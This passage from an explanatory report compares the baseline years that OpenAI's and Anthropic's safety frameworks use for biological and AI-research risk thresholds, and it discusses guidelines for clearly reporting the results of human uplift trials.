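Large developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Several of these thresholds use a fixed reference point.

| Developer and threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, AI that speeds up AI research | OpenAI's researchers, or the pace of progress, in 2024 |
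| Anthropic, novel biological or chemical weapons | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, known biological or chemical weapons | No year given |
| Anthropic, AI that speeds up AI research | The pace of progress without significant help from AI |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the others come from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

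The choice of year matters because ChatGPT was released between 2021 and 2023. A trial that matched OpenAI's 2021 reference point would give the control group no chatbot, while one that matched Anthropic's 2023 reference point would allow the chatbots available that year. Both are hard to set up, because researchers can block today's AI tools but can't bring back the web of 2021 or find many participants who have never learned anything from a chatbot.

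Fixing the baseline year prevents the slow drift that marginal comparisons allow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest, as having reached the company's High threshold for biological and chemical risk. Compared with OpenAI's previous models, a small new model might have looked harmless. Once most new models are above the fixed 2021 threshold, however, finding out which of them is more dangerous requires another measure.

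A developer that sets fixed thresholds can still make arguments about marginal risk later in the process. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. Its policy therefore lets it justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models pose risks anyway. When it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies on this argument, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the decision. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

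These conditions seem useful because they require the company to publish the total alongside the increment. But they don't limit the total, and the company itself judges how high it is.

A developer can also change the reference point by rewriting the document. The version history in Anthropic (2026) lists a complete rewrite in February 2026 and three updates by the end of May, one of which revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Such changes may be justified, but anyone comparing two models' results should check that both developers' thresholds, or both versions of one threshold, refer to the same year.

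### Naming the comparison

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends dropping the phrase "human uplift study". "Uplift" suggests that the model helped, so it is an odd word for a result such as the laboratory trial's −1.4 points. Its meaning also varies between organisations. Some use it for any gain in human performance, some use it for help to people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next.

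The guidelines suggest naming the system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual (what people had instead of the system). They also give a template for stating results, which for the laboratory trial would read roughly like this: among novices in the Boston area, access to mid-2025 models as well as the internet changed the share who completed three core laboratory tasks over eight weeks from 6.6% to 5.2% (ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with access to the internet with AI tools blocked.

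This is much clumsier than "no uplift", but it shows that the interval is wide and that the control group had no AI summaries. The guidelines also recommend a P value below 0.005 for any new claim about what AI causes. The laboratory trial's P values for growing cells, 0.02 for succeeding sooner and 0.025 for the success rate among participants who attended regularly, would count only as suggestive.

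The template is harder to fill in for the computer-based study because the 4.16 figure combines two designs. In the first, 47 people each worked in one condition, while in the second, ten people switched between conditions in a fixed order. A careful writer would have to describe both designs before giving the figure.
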